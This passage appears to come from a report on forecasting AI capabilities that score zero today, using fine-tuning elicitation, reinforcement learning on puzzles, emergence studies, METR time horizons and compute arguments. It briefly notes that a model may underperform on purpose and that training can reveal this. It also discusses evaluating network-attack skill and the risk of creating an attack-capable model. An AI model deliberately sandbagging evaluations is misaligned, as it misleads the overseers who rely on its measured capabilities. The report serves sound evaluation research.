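A change in pretraining data can make any such forecast wrong. The same study found that, for equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K than older ones. The difference disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning. The newer models probably scored higher because developers had begun to put more material resembling the tests into pretraining. If a developer does this with the next model, that model will succeed earlier than a forecast based on older models implies. Snell and colleagues saw a similar effect in two OpenLLaMA series.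 The second, which differed mainly in its pretraining text, passed the MMLU threshold earlier than the first. Their method predicted this order, but only because they had checkpoints from both series.

Chance also affects when a capability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs, each with a different random starting point, at each of several model sizes. The same capability appeared at different stages in different runs, although larger models acquired it earlier on average. Ranking models by loss instead of training time may remove some of this variation, but a forecast fitted to checkpoints from a single run can't show how much remains.

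*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the gap between pretrained models and those with further training depends on the task. Evaluators therefore can't account for fine-tuning by adding a standard correction to scores from before it, and have to measure the gap for each kind of task.

### Learning from a record of zeros

Fine-tuning on examples needs someone who can write correct answers. Reinforcement learning can work without them because the model makes its own attempts and the training favours those that earn a higher reward. But when the model scores zero, no attempt earns a higher reward than the others.

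Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this case using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the player has to build a factory that accepts robots with the right tape. In the HAS puzzles, the right tape is any that contains a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, describes its factory in a programming language that the team invented for the purpose, so its training data could not have contained solutions in that language. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

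The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each puzzle 16 times and compares the rewards within the group. If only one attempt succeeds, its reward of 1 is above the group average of 1/16, so training makes similar answers more likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. As expected, the model did not improve when the team rewarded only complete solutions.

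To fix this, they gave credit for each test a program passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten gets 0.6 and one that passes four gets 0.4, so training can favour the first even though both are wrong. But after about 100 steps, the partial scores levelled off, and fewer than one attempt in 10,000 solved a whole puzzle. This is probably because a program can get partial credit without the right idea. For example, one that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted.

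But complete solutions had become just common enough to learn from, so the team switched back to rewarding only those. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all, so the period below 1% took about 350,000 attempts. The trained model also solved the 100 test puzzles, which it had not practised on.

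That flat stretch complicates using the amount of training to measure how far a model is from a capability, because the success rate gave little indication of how much training remained. An evaluator who stopped after 400 steps would have reported that the model was barely improving, when it was close to mastering the puzzles.

Failure after training is also hard to interpret. On a harder family, PREPEND, the same procedure never produced a complete solution, perhaps because the puzzles were beyond the model or perhaps because partial credit was the wrong kind of help. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues tried to prepare the model for HAS with easier puzzles instead, comparing two families of similar difficulty. The model had near-complete success on HAS after training on puzzles that involved recognising patterns, as HAS does, but made little progress after training on puzzles that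 treated the colours as digits of a number. A team that had tried only the second family might have concluded that the model couldn't learn HAS.

### Whether the training adds anything new

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do. Sun and colleagues describe a study by Yue and colleagues (2025) that compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without giving it new ones. Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar limit on theoretical grounds. But Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training extended what a model could solve, particularly on puzzles where it had done poorly at first.

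The HAS result appears to strongly support the second camp, since the model went from solving nothing to solving almost everything. The model gained a new capability by the rule in the first section, which counts a task as out of reach after 128 straight failures. A sceptic could reply that 128 attempts are too few, and that training might have amplified a very rare success. Even if the team tried all 100 test puzzles 128 times each, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of failing every time.

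The sceptical claim may be impossible to refute in its strictest form. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so it could already have produced any correct program by chance. The same is true of a model that outputs random letters. The claim is informative only if it concerns solutions that the model would produce in a realistic number of attempts, and the HAS experiment counts against that version. Rewarding complete solutions from the start failed, which suggests that they were too rare to turn up during training, yet the model learned to produce them once it got partial credit.

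Yue's finding may still describe most training in practice. When a model already succeeds sometimes, the quickest way to a higher reward is to do more of what works. Sun and colleagues accept that training can either reinforce existing skills or teach new ones, depending on the task's difficulty and the reward's design. Their evidence for new skills comes mostly from artificial puzzles and small models, though they saw the same sudden rise with a 14-billion-parameter model and with programs that simulate bouncing balls.

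The bouncing-ball results also suggest that the model learned more than the answers to its training problems, though the skill was narrow. After training on simple scenes, it solved 60–70% of scenes that combined two features it had seen separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none before training. It stayed near zero on scenes with perfectly repeating motion, which required a different approach.

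More recent work has mostly tried to measure how much of a success comes from the training and how much was there before.

### Hidden or newly taught

A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have had a hidden capability that the training brought out, or it may have learned the capability from the training data. The difference matters for safety because someone who obtains the model's weights (its learned parameters) could bring out a hidden capability with a few examples and little money, while teaching the model a new one takes more data and probably more expertise.

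Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both kinds of model can start from the same zero and improve with training, so the scores alone don't separate them. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs. Before each training example, the evaluator records the model's loss on the correct answer, then lets the model learn from it. At the end, the evaluator measures the average loss on new examples and calculates

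information absorbed = sum of the losses during training − *n* × final loss on new examples

where *n* is the number of training examples.

Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model guesses on five questions, then learns what the evaluator wants, and its loss drops to 0.1 bits for the rest. Its losses add up to 109.5 bits. The fully trained model would still lose 100 bits on the same questions, so the first model absorbed 9.5 bits from training. The second model improves steadily across all 1,000 questions. Its losses add up to about 1,050 bits, so it absorbed about 950, a hundred times as much. The first model almost certainly had the capability already, while the second learned a good deal from the examples.

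A few examples are enough in the first case because the model only has to pick among things it can already do. If asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4", or "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of answer is wanted. A model that has to learn the task from nothing needs more examples. If a task requires 100 facts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see them all. In such cases, Donoway and colleagues expect each additional example to become more useful for a while, as the model gets close to the full set.

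The measure depends on the training method. If a model has to learn an unfamiliar answer format, the measure also counts information that has nothing to do with the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Their paper develops the theory with simple invented cases and leaves tests on real models to a companion paper. There is no natural cut-off between the two categories, so a result of 300 bits could reasonably count as either.

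The figures from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow a rougher comparison for MMLU. Their 64,000 fine-tuning questions contain about 19 million tokens. Training a model of 410 million parameters on them takes around 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, but it lowered the threshold by more than 9 × 10²¹ operations. The fine-tuning thus replaced almost 200,000 times as much pretraining compute as it used. It can hardly have taught the model as much about MMLU's many subjects as that pretraining would have, especially as the questions came from other tests. Most likely the model already had some of the knowledge and learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

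Experiments by Snell and colleagues support this. On MMLU, fine-tuning restricted to rank-1 updates, an extremely small kind of change to the weights, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five hardly moved it. An evaluator who had tried only better prompts would have missed a capability that slight training brought out. The experiments didn't include prompts with hundreds of examples, which might have had a larger effect.

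HAS is closer to the other end. The model needed hundreds of thousands of attempts, each with feedback from a checking program, to learn to solve puzzles in a language it had never seen. Before this training, though, it could already write programs that passed some of the tests.

Success after fine-tuning will often reflect both what the model learned in pretraining and what fine-tuning added. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether very small models can work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The study first trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model, to measure what pretraining had supplied, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Pretraining accounted for 60% of the improvement over a random baseline in the smallest model and 47% in the largest. The share fell because fine-tuning added more in larger models, while pretraining's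 contribution stayed roughly the same. The largest model had only 57 million parameters, but if the pattern held for much larger ones, success after fine-tuning would be weaker and weaker evidence of what a model had learned in pretraining as models grew.

A model can score zero because of its earlier training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites evidence that fine-tuning can hide a capability that simple changes to the model easily restore. A model may also underperform on purpose. Training it on the task is one way to check for this, because training can raise its score without its cooperation.

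### What it costs

The evaluator needs access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the training. A government institute may get this by agreement, but most outside researchers can't freely fine-tune a leading company's newest model. Forecasting also requires checkpoints from earlier in pretraining. Going by their published set-up, Snell and colleagues did about 80 fine-tuning runs for the MMLU forecast and about 190 for CoLA.

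Training data may be scarcer still. Benchmarks such as GSM8K come with thousands of solved problems. For a task that no model can do and few people have done, someone has to write the solutions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. The evaluator must also keep the training data separate from the test. A model fine-tuned on the exact network in The Last Ones might learn the route through that network and little about attacking others.

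Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead of on solutions, so the compute it needs depends on how long each attempt is. The HAS puzzles needed answers of at most about 10,000 tokens, yet a run of 1,000 training steps still occupied 16 high-end processors for three days. The 32 steps of The Last Ones could supply partial credit as the puzzle tests did. But with 768 attempts per training step and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a single training step could use 77 billion tokens, and 450 training steps could use about 35 trillion.

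The last drawback is that successful training can produce a dangerous model. If an evaluator tests whether a model can learn to break into networks, and it learns, the evaluator then has a model that can break into networks. Its weights need strict protection, as do the training examples, which could be used to teach another model. Evaluators can reduce the danger by training on a harmless task that resembles the real one, but much then depends on choosing a task that resembles it in the right way. The two preparatory families for HAS were about equally difficult, and only one of them helped.

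## Comparing models and tasks to forecast a first success

An evaluator who can't train a model on a task, or doesn't want to create a dangerous model by doing so, can still compare the model with others. If each new model gets slightly better at something related to the task, the evaluator may be able to extrapolate to the first success. Whether this works depends on whether abilities develop gradually or appear all at once, which researchers have disputed since 2022.

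### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. If so, a score of zero doesn't indicate when a model will first succeed.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others.

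| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right on average | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

From the top row to the bottom, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of a perfect answer rises by a factor of about 40,000.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. The PassUntil experiments described earlier showed the same thing at much lower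 success rates.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had listed emergent abilities. More than 92% of the listed cases were scored either by exact match with the reference answer or by marking the model's top-ranked option right or wrong. The team also produced a jump on purpose. They took image-processing networks that got steadily better at reconstructing pictures and counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cut-off, which made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

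A well-known example of emergence fits this account. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as four digits with independent errors, the models got about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. Digit accuracy therefore rose fairly steadily, given that the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one.

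### Jumps that remain

Berti and colleagues doubt that this explains emergence away. They point out that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and the model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer's team plotted the results from the larger test on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

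The better evidence against the scoring explanation is that some jumps persist under graded scoring. Wei's team had already found some, for instance in modular arithmetic and in translation from French to English. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and measured the probability they gave to the correct option in exam questions. That probability still stayed flat and then rose. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models began to memorise them abruptly above a certain size, even when the measure was the loss on held-out text. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the scoring explanation, which depends on loss falling smoothly.

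By contrast, the survey describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across several thousand models from a public leaderboard. The large number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. If each model family jumps at a different size, pooling the families will produce a smooth curve.

Scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that models cannot have emergent abilities. An evaluator whose model scores zero can give partial credit to check whether the scoring is likely to be hiding progress. It probably is if the share of correct steps has been rising from model to model while complete successes stayed at zero. If the partial score is flat too, there is still no trend to extrapolate.

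A rising partial score isn't enough to predict when a model will first succeed, as the step counts on The Last Ones showed. Self-correction adds to the uncertainty. If a model gets 90% of steps right on the first try but notices and fixes half of its mistakes, it finishes the 50-step task 8% of the time instead of 0.5%.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced it using five model families and twelve benchmarks, following the calculation for each question from the model's raw probabilities to its final mark.

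The probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, tends to rise predictably with training compute. But its score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. If the correct option gets 40%, the model is marked right when the other 60% is split evenly among three wrong options, but wrong when all 60% goes to one of them. Predicting the probability of the correct option is therefore not enough to predict the score.

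On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of questions. Considering only the listed answer options lowered this share to about 40%, and converting the probabilities into right or wrong lowered it further. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out.

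The 2024 paper also tested the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to how much probability the model puts on each option. Switching to this score had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it did little to make scores more predictable in the 2024 paper, so a curve can be smooth and still be hard to extrapolate.

The obvious remedy is to forecast the probability of the correct answer and of each wrong one separately. In the team's data, the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tended to rise together, but at any given probability of the correct answer, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. It is unclear whether such forecasts would be accurate enough. They also need the model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers, and a task like The Last Ones has no such list.

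### Luck in training

A jump can also come from chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data.

At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But researchers usually train just one model of each size, so they see a sudden jump when one model fails and the next larger one succeeds. The models still split into these two groups when the team measured their loss instead of counting perfect answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

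Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would be too expensive. The team therefore took an existing model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it again with 80 different seeds. Exam questions made up a tenth of the training data. Some of the models scored near 0% on an exam benchmark, and others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. A version three times as large consistently scored around the level of guessing or higher. The models near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about learning the subjects.

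If large models behave in the same way, a zero can result from chance differences between training runs, which repeated attempts with one model cannot reveal. Suppose half of all training runs with a certain recipe would produce a model that can do a task, and the developer's only run produces one that can't. An evaluator could give that model ten thousand attempts and correctly conclude that it cannot do the task, but a second run with the same recipe would still have an even chance of producing a model that can.

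In the addition experiment, the first successful models appeared at sizes well below the size at which most models succeeded. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting both how likely a run is to succeed and how good a successful run will be. However, a developer who does only one large run per recipe has almost no data on the likelihood of success.

### Early signs inside the model

If an ability depends on a particular internal mechanism, researchers may be able to see the mechanism form before the score changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026) looked for such mechanisms in the models from the previous section whose abilities emerged at different times. These models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

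One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. All ten runs learned the task at the two largest model sizes, but some runs at the smaller sizes never did. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to draw on. One head learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the earlier copy of the sequence.

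The researchers then took a checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from a checkpoint just after the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck and that the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else it needed. However, the researchers could choose the 16 heads only because they already had a checkpoint that succeeded.

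A forecast has to work without that checkpoint. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, claims to have done this for induction, the ability to predict B after A when the pair "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Induction needs an attention head that looks at the previous token, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language and raised an alarm when the head's score passed a fixed threshold. The ability appeared a median of 975 training steps after the alarm, which is roughly the last 15% of the training needed to reach it.

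Half of the 30 runs served to calibrate the forecast. In all 15 others, the ability appeared within a predicted window of 300 steps. The improvement over a simple guess is modest, because all 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Always guessing the middle of that range would have been off by at most 875 steps. Training loss ranked the models in the right order just as well, but only about 50 steps in advance.

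Howe then kept the rule fixed and applied it to new set-ups, where the window contained 10 out of 10 cases and then 9 out of 10. In a language without repetition, which gives a model no way to learn induction, the head never formed and the rule raised no alarm. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful for another reason, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. These errors disappeared when the rule also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. A change in the learning rate or batch size could more than double the delay, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, which held in five further runs.

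These results are promising, but they come from a single author who studied one ability in very small models. Howe registered the predictions in advance, but in his own public code repository rather than with an independent body. The method also requires a known precursor, and Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities people worry about don't have one. Nobody knows, for example, which attention heads would form shortly before a model could take over a company network. Even if somebody did, 15% of a three-month training run is about two weeks' notice. That would help a developer decide whether to tighten security, but it would not help a minister plan for next year.

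### Forecasting from general ability

Longer forecasts usually start from how fast models improve in general. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this and chose a two-step method.

1. Draw a straight line through the leading models' ratings over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and pick the better one.
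2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score on the benchmark of interest.

A test of the methods on 38 existing models used older models to predict the best scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. Replacing the rating with a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but those scores are not always available for leading models.

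In early 2025, the team predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87% with the best public harnesses. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%, so the second forecast was about six points too high. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the difference, since the audit implied that a model with no inside knowledge of the benchmark could solve at most about 84%.

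That is a good forecast, but the benchmark was easy to place on the curve because models had already solved many of its problems. An S-shaped curve has two unknowns, its steepness and where it begins to rise. When every model has scored zero, a curve that begins to rise next month fits the data as well as one that begins to rise in ten years.

A model's work on easier tasks can give a better estimate of its ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only tasks that the models had solved, so their scores were identical. Another AI model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these judgements to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. The average squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older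 one.

The method was less reliable on older data. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. A forecast would have been most useful then, because those models solved problems in a new way. The method also measures only the model, so someone has to determine how hard an unsolved task is before the method can be used to forecast success on it.

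### Measuring difficulty in human time

Human working time gives a task a place on the scale before any model has solved it. This is the idea behind the time horizon of METR (2026), the non-profit mentioned in the opening section. METR had people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

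chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number *b* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the curve. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1 at 289 minutes to 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, when the task is almost eleven times shorter. This makes *b* about 0.585, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds by a third.

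A task of 40 hours, or one working week, is 8.3 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the curve gives the model a 22% chance of success on it. The horizon would have to double about three times for that chance to reach 50%. This would take 12 months if it doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, or 21 months if it doubles every seven, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025. The model was released in November 2025, so the forecast date for a 50% chance is November 2026 or August 2027.

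A model's first success on a task can come before the date at which it succeeds half the time. If Opus 4.5 had a 22% chance of success in every attempt at a given 40-hour task, ten attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time, so we would already expect a first success. However, the 22% is an average over tasks and need not apply to any one of them. If the model fails a particular task ten times, we can't tell from the curve whether the task is hard or the model was unlucky.

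### How much the curve assumes

METR chose a logistic curve, but other curves pass through the same two points. The table compares the logistic curve with a curve based on the normal distribution and a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last.

| Curve | Chance at 27 minutes | Chance at 289 minutes | Chance at 40 hours | Chance at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
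| Logistic | 80% | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| Normal | 80% | 50% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Weibull | 80% | 50% | 15% | 0.0004% |

For 40-hour tasks, the choice of curve changes the estimate somewhat. For 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a working year, the logistic estimate is several thousand times the Weibull estimate. The logistic curve implies that Opus 4.5 would complete 1% of the tasks that take a person six years, which is hard to believe. Evaluators should not use the far end of the logistic curve to estimate very rare successes on very long tasks.

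METR's test suite also has few long tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took eight hours or more. METR's January 2026 revision raised the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. With so little data, the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's time horizon originally extended beyond 20 hours, although The Decoder reports that METR considered this upper end noise. The revised suite moved the central estimate only slightly, to 320 minutes. More recently, METR has warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks, so a week-long task is well outside the range it can reliably measure.

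Human time is also harder to measure on long tasks. In its original study, METR counted people who had not finished after eight hours as having failed, so the length of a week-long task has to be estimated. Critics have also noticed that some models do better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. This pattern suggests that the longer tasks in the suite are unusual in some way, and a curve that only goes down can't represent it.

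The Last Ones gives a rough test of how well the scale applies to a new task. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If success declines with length as it did for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 should have completed the attack in about 43% of its attempts. It failed all ten, which would happen about one time in 250 at that rate. Evidently the attack was harder for the model than a typical software task of the same length, AISI's estimate of the human time was too low, or the token limit reduced the model's success. An official who relied on the time horizon would have expected the first success one model too early.

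### Tracking more than time

One proposal is to improve such forecasts by recording several features of each task. Each feature should be measurable before any model succeeds, easy to interpret and stable in its trend, and together the features should explain most of what makes tasks hard. Human time meets the first three conditions fairly well, but it probably does not explain most of the difficulty. Among tasks that take a person two hours, some have clear instructions and an automatic check, while others are vague and need judgement. If models do worse on the vague tasks and the test contains mostly clear ones, the time horizon will overstate how well models can do ordinary work.

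Additional features could include what a person would charge for the task, what a customer would pay for the result, and how much information a human has to give an AI model for the two to finish the task together. The last resembles the expert help that Phuong's team counted. Not every plausible feature is useful. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs with the price that the client paid, and the price was a surprisingly weak predictor of how hard a job was for models.

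The proposal favours the combined cost of human and AI labour as the main measure. People increasingly refuse to do long programming tasks without AI help, so a measure that lets them use it is easier to collect. It also covers tasks that need several people with different skills. But AI labour gets cheaper every year, so the cost of the same task will fall, and evaluators would have to keep separate sets of tasks for different dates.

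More features also mean more parameters to estimate. With 31 long tasks, a forecaster who uses eight features could easily fit noise. For now, the features may be most useful as a check. If a model fails mainly on vague tasks, or mainly on tasks that need several tools, the forecaster should expect it to fail on an unsolved task with that feature, whatever the task's length.

### Benchmarks that began near zero

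Forecasters can also look at how long earlier low scores lasted. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best score was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with the second harness described earlier.

In hindsight, an S-shaped curve like the one Pimpale's team used would fit these scores reasonably well. The corresponding odds roughly tripled each month from March to July and roughly doubled each month from July to September. But in March, a forecaster had only scores close to zero and could not estimate the growth rate. If the odds had grown by only 30% a month, the September score would have been about 2%.

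Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous set of puzzles, also began near zero and then climbed. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. These scores aren't quite comparable, because the first is from the original 50 problems and the second is from the corrected edition, which has 43.

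These cases show that a score near zero can be followed by near-complete success in about a year, and sometimes in half that time, but not how often this happens, because the selection of cases favours tasks that models will solve soon. People remember and write about the benchmarks that models have solved, while a benchmark that stays at zero attracts little attention because its scores don't distinguish between models. Designers also tend to choose tasks that are slightly beyond current models, that humans can do, and whose answers a computer can check.

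By contrast, Epoch AI gave four models 68 open Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the run with a fixed budget, three of the four models solved none. By the formula for repeated failures, each of these three has an average success probability of at most 4.3% on problems of this kind at that budget.

The fourth model solved at least one problem, so the test could register success. For the problems that no model solved, there is little evidence beyond the score of zero. No person has solved them either, so there is no human working time with which to place them on METR's scale. Some might need one clever idea and others a new branch of mathematics, but the score would be zero in both cases. The zero also applies only to the models and budget tested, and newer models or larger budgets may already have made it out of date.

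A fairer record would start with every benchmark, including obscure ones, on which the best model scored below a threshold such as 1% on a certain date. Researchers would then follow all of them for several years with the same rules for harness and budget. The shares solved after one year and after two would give forecasters base rates for a new benchmark on which models score zero. Those rates would still cover only tasks that somebody thought worth turning into a benchmark, so an official worried about a particular attack would have to judge how similar it is to those tasks.

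## Forecasting from resources, past inventions and expert judgement

When every model scores zero on a task, partial scores are flat, and no easier benchmark tests the same skill, a forecaster has almost nothing to extrapolate. The forecaster can still estimate the resources the task requires, look at how long comparable inventions took, or ask experts in the field. Each method produces a probability even without test data, so it matters how much of that probability comes from evidence and how much from assumptions.

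### The argument from the brain

Erdil's argument for starting from resources runs as follows.

1. Trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do a little, because the rate of past progress is informative about the rate of future progress.
2. For pre-emergence tasks, trends mislead. Forecasters who rely on them tend to imagine today's AI with lower costs and fewer mistakes, and they overlook abilities that no system has yet.
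3. The human brain performs these tasks with resources that we can roughly estimate, so the tasks are possible within those resources.
4. Forecasts for such tasks should therefore depend on when AI developers will have equivalent resources.

He lists four conditions that together should be enough to build a neural network for any cognitive task a person can do.

- *Running speed.* The network performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rough estimate for the brain.
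- *Training compute.* Training takes 10²⁴ operations, which is what a brain at that speed would perform in a billion seconds, or about 30 years.
- *Data.* The network sees as much training data as a person does while learning.
- *Algorithm.* Developers have a training algorithm as good as the brain's. It should be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome that encodes ours is no bigger than that. Finding it should take much less than 10⁴⁵ operations, because thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution can have done.

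Erdil believes that developers already meet the first three conditions for most tasks. He thinks they lack the algorithm, and he takes the absence of superhuman AI in many fields as evidence of this.

### How the estimate works

Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find the algorithm. Erdil assumes the amount is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the total developers have already used and 10⁴⁵ operations. He puts the total so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and expects it to grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by 2030.

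chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = orders of magnitude covered by 2030 ÷ orders of magnitude still to search

A search starting from 10²⁶ covers 19 orders of magnitude, so the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is 3/19, or 16%. Starting from 10³⁰, it is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil uses the higher figure and halves it to 10% in case the forecasting model is wrong. He thinks the real chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the AI model.

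The table shows what happens to the estimate, before halving, when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Orders covered | Orders to search | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 10²⁸, limit of 10⁴⁵, thousandfold growth | 3 | 17 | 18% |
| Start at 10²⁶ | 3 | 19 | 16% |
| Start at 10³⁰ | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Limit of 10⁴⁰ | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Limit of 10³⁵ | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Hundredfold growth | 2 | 17 | 12% |

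A ten-thousand-fold error in the starting point hardly matters. The upper limit matters much more, and it is also the weakest number in the calculation. It is the most computation evolution could have done, but evolution may have done far less, and researchers don't have to search as blindly as it did.

The assumption of an even spread affects the result even more. If the forecaster keeps the range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴⁵ but makes the middle most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at both ends, the chance by 2030 is 6%. If the probability is highest at 10²⁸ and falls steadily to zero at 10⁴⁵, the chance is 32%. And if every *number of operations* is equally likely, instead of every order of magnitude, the chance is about one in 100 trillion, because nearly all the numbers below 10⁴⁵ are close to 10⁴⁵. Few people would defend that last assumption, but the facts about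 the brain don't rule it out. Erdil chose the even spread because he saw no easy way to narrow the range, so the 10% mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the search.

### What the brain leaves open

Birds proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, but nobody could have worked out the date by watching them. Similarly, the brain is evidence that a capability is possible, but not of when AI will have it. Erdil gets his date from the expected growth in computing, so he also extrapolates a trend, but in an input to AI research instead of a test score.

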